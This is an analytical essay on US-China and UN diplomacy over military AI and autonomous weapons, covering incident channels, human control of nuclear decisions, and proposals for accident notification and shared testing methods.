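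The channel is the closest AI equivalent so far to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but its rules are unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, could not establish which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a report would contain. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that the two sides had also been discussing better communication in general.

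Testing entered the official US-China agenda on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He was probably referring to commercial language models. Tests of whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack would be of little use to an engineer testing a target recogniser in snow, though they might help armed forces that use the same chatbot for planning.

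Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is one American official's account of a private meeting. It is plausible because, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi publicly urged the two countries that same day to keep AI under human control.

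It is harder to identify anything the agreement would stop. Neither country is known to have planned to let software start a major operation. An autonomous drone hunting radar vehicles would hardly count as one, nor would a ship's gun firing at missiles without waiting for an order. Even if software recommended every target in a campaign and an officer approved each one in a few seconds, a human would still have taken part in every decision.

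Russia has been mostly absent from these exchanges. Trump, Xi and President Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) reports only general language about nuclear risks.

The timing of these talks does not suggest that military engineers brought them about. The Pentagon issued its first autonomy directive in 2012, and Chinese authors were publishing worries about unreliable weapons by 2020. Yet the talks began when presidents agreed to them, lapsed when political attention shifted, and resumed after another summit. Military writing may have made officials more receptive, but no public document shows that it did. CSET and RAND both recommended dialogue in their reviews of Chinese writing, but nothing shows that either government acted on the advice.

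### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The widest negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, risk assessment and mitigation should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of emerging technologies in any weapon. The United States, China, Russia and India all accepted this principle, but it is not legally binding and does not specify which tests a state should run.

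China has proposed a ban limited to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it listed five characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, they act without any human intervention, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The last resembles Burenok's fear of a system that changes its own algorithms. But if a weapon must have all five characteristics, the ban would cover few weapons that any army would want. For example, it would not cover a drone that operators could switch off, even if the drone recognised targets badly.

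In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work on a possible text on lethal autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the group, had announced consensus among all 128 states. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down" but also counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules.

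The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with that report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pushed for a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules, The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

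On 21 November, the conference agreed to start drafting an instrument. Experts have two years to draw it up by consensus, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The Science Diplomat presented this as progress after 13 years of discussion. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) stressed the lack of a treaty mandate and blamed American and Russian opposition. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blamed Russia for blocking formal negotiations.

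Both descriptions are fair, because drafting is a step beyond discussion but each of the 128 states can still block the result. The states reportedly disagreed about the legal force of the rules and the timetable. A government can believe that autonomous weapons will misfire and still reject a treaty, because it expects to test its own weapons well, doubts that rivals would comply, or wants to remain free to decide later.

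### What unofficial dialogues have produced

In a track-two dialogue, people outside government from rival states discuss problems that officials find awkward, often with officials' knowledge. The best-documented one on military AI is the series between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, which produced the reports on AI terms that Xiao and colleagues describe. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an interview with the American participant R. David Edelman, shows that after seven years the participants were also concerned about AI's uses in cyberattacks and biology.

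Definitions are a modest but useful product. When Chinese officials say *anquan*, Americans need to know whether they mean accidents or attacks. According to a CSIS (2025) collection on nuclear policy, poor AI terminology and missing technical detail also often hinder discussion of nuclear command. However, a glossary's value depends on who uses it, and there is no public evidence that officials took their wording in Geneva or Lima from the Tsinghua and Brookings reports.

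Scientists have reached broader agreements. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, prominent Chinese and Western AI researchers endorsed "red lines" for AI, including limits on systems that copy themselves or help to design weapons of mass destruction. These researchers worry mainly about very capable civilian models, so their red lines would be of little help to two navies dealing with a stray drone boat.

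### A common vocabulary and shared test methods

Four proposals would use the militaries' shared concerns more directly. The easiest is a common vocabulary for testing. It would build on the names of the failures, which are the most widely shared part of the evidence, and would help where one term, such as "automation bias", has several meanings.

A state would reveal almost nothing by agreeing to definitions, since its manuals and journals already contain them. Negotiators could test the definitions by giving each side the same 20 invented incidents and asking it to label each one an accident or an attack. If the two sides agreed on only 10, they would have done no better than chance. Nobody could force a ministry to use the agreed terms internally, but foreign readers could check whether it used them in its public documents.

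Exchanging test methods is more ambitious. It responds to the concern that systems will fail in conditions their testers left out, and both sides admit that their methods are incomplete. Both militaries could use better ways to choose test conditions or detect when a model has drifted.

An even exchange would require more new disclosure from the PLA than from the Pentagon. The Pentagon has already published hundreds of pages on testing, which Chinese engineers can read without offering anything in return, while the PLA has published very little. The proposal is therefore more attractive to Washington than to Beijing.

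Test methods can also expose weaknesses. If one side's cold-weather tests stopped at −10°C, the other would know to look for faults at −30°C. The Pentagon has already accepted some of this risk, since DOT&E reports publicly that many test plans leave out arctic conditions. But DOT&E doesn't usually say which weapons those plans were for, which is the detail an enemy would need most.

AI is harder for rival states to share safely than encryption. Rivals can safely use the same published encryption method because the secret is in the key, which each user keeps and can change. A trained model has no separate key. Its weaknesses are spread through the same numbers that make it work, and a rival with a similar model may find similar weaknesses in both.

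Engineers could reduce the exposure by practising on a public image-recognition program that neither army uses. Both sides could test it on the same photographs and compare results. If one team found errors in 3% of cases and the other in 12%, they would learn that one method was missing something. The exercise would show whether each side understood the methods, but not whether it applied them to its weapons. Only inspectors with access to the weapons could find that out, and neither side is likely to let them in.

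### Notifying a rival of accidents

Accident notification has the closest precedents. It is meant to keep one side from mistaking the other's malfunction for an attack, a risk that authors in Bresnick's sample and Prokofiev's article on drone swarms both describe in some form. In a September 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could risk nuclear war. The American and Chinese incident channel could carry similar notices about AI incidents.

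The agreement would need a threshold that officers can apply quickly. This could be an observable event, such as an unmanned vehicle firing without orders or leaving its permitted area near the other side's forces. "An AI failure" would be a poorer threshold, because engineers may take weeks to establish whether software, a broken part or an enemy caused an incident. The 1971 agreement avoided this problem by covering "unexplained" incidents, so neither side had to establish the cause before contacting the other.

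A state that gave notice would admit that it had lost control of a system at a particular time and place. This would be embarrassing, but when the system is a boat drifting towards a foreign warship, the rival state can already see it. The rival could check the notice against its own radar and satellite images.

Suppose a force has 20 such accidents in a year and its rival's sensors detect five. If the force reports only those five, it will appear to comply perfectly. The rival cannot mistake the other 15 for attacks, because it never noticed them. Hiding them would do more harm to a scheme meant to help both sides learn about reliability, because their engineers would be studying an unrepresentative quarter of the accidents.

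A channel also helps only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China had suspended several military talks the previous August over a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. Beijing treated contact partly as something to withdraw in protest. If a channel closes during a dispute, the two sides can't use it when they are most likely to misread an accident. Annual meetings between the officers who would use the channel, like those under the 1972 agreement, might make it more dependable.

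### Human control of nuclear launch

The United States and China have accepted the principle that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. One reason for the principle is that opaque software might give a warning that nobody can check in time. Another is that many militaries believe only a person can bear responsibility for such a decision. The two governments can support the principle for different reasons, so they do not need to agree about why AI fails.

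A nuclear power could not prove that it was keeping the promise without revealing some of its most closely guarded secrets, because an inspector would need to see how warnings reach a leader and how orders reach a missile crew. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a small piece of software will never take a forbidden action, but a rival could trust the proof only after confirming that the same software was running in the real system. For now, each side can check only the other's published doctrine and statements, and must take the rest on trust.

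The promise also covers only the final decision. In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more and partly because he did not fully trust the system. He was right, as reflected sunlight had triggered the warning. With a more reliable system he might have believed it, and his superiors would then have made a fully human decision based on false information.

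A stronger agreement would therefore also cover warnings of attack. States could promise that no AI system will be the only source of such a warning, or that officers will train with false warnings that they are expected to reject. A rival could not verify either promise directly, but published training rules might provide some evidence, and so might retired officers in countries where they can speak.

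### Whether candour would help an attacker

The main objection to these proposals is that knowing how a rival's AI fails also helps in attacking it. Military writers take this for granted. Articles in Chinese military publications on countering an enemy's AI treat its data, algorithms and computing power as targets. Sergeantov and his co-authors described the complexity of an opponent's command systems as an opportunity. American testers practise attacking AI as well as defending it.

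Some arguments for dialogue strengthen the objection. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials recommended talks as a way to gain insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may have been a sensible way to win support in Washington, but a Chinese official who read it would have good reason to say less.

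Supporters of dialogue reply that states can treat accidents and attacks separately, as the American and Soviet navies did in 1972. To test this, suppose an American drone meant to hunt radar vehicles crosses a border and fires on a snow-covered lorry. The consequences would depend on what the Americans disclosed.

| What the Americans might disclose | Value to a rival deciding whether this was an attack | Value to a rival planning an attack |
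|---|---|---|
| The drone fired without orders, with the time and place | High | Low |
| They have grounded all drones of that type | High | Some, while the drones are grounded |
| The drone's error rate in tests | Low | Some |
| The software mistakes snow-covered lorries for radar vehicles | Low in the first hours | High: it could use lorries as decoys |

The separation works fairly well for notification, because the facts that calm a crisis are mostly about what happened, while an attacker most wants to know why it happened. It works much less well for exchanges about the causes of failure, because a precise description of a distribution shift often describes an adversarial example too. Snow accidentally made the lorry resemble a radar vehicle, but an enemy could produce the same effect with white paint.

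If the rival was jamming radio signals in the area, it could infer from even a bare notice that the drone lost control that its jamming probably worked. The Americans may not know about the jamming, so they cannot be sure in advance that a notice is harmless. They would have to weigh the risk of revealing this information against the danger that the rival will respond to the strike as an act of war.

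A state could also lie and describe a deliberate strike as a malfunction. Suppose that in peacetime 10% of unexplained strikes are deliberate, every state that has an accident reports it, and half of attackers falsely report one. After receiving a report, the rival should put the chance that the strike was deliberate at about 5%, or 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.90). In a severe crisis, when half of such strikes might be deliberate, the same report would lower the chance only from 50% to 33%. If every attacker lied, a report would not change the rival's estimate.

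Reports are therefore least convincing in a crisis, when both sides need them most. It would help if a state reporting an accident also took a visible step that an attacker would be reluctant to take, such as grounding its drones where satellites can see them. If every state that has an accident does this, and only one attacker in ten is willing to, the chance that the strike was deliberate falls to about 9% in the severe crisis. But a commander who expected to need those drones the next morning might refuse to ground them even after a real accident, and the rival would then have reason to suspect an attack.
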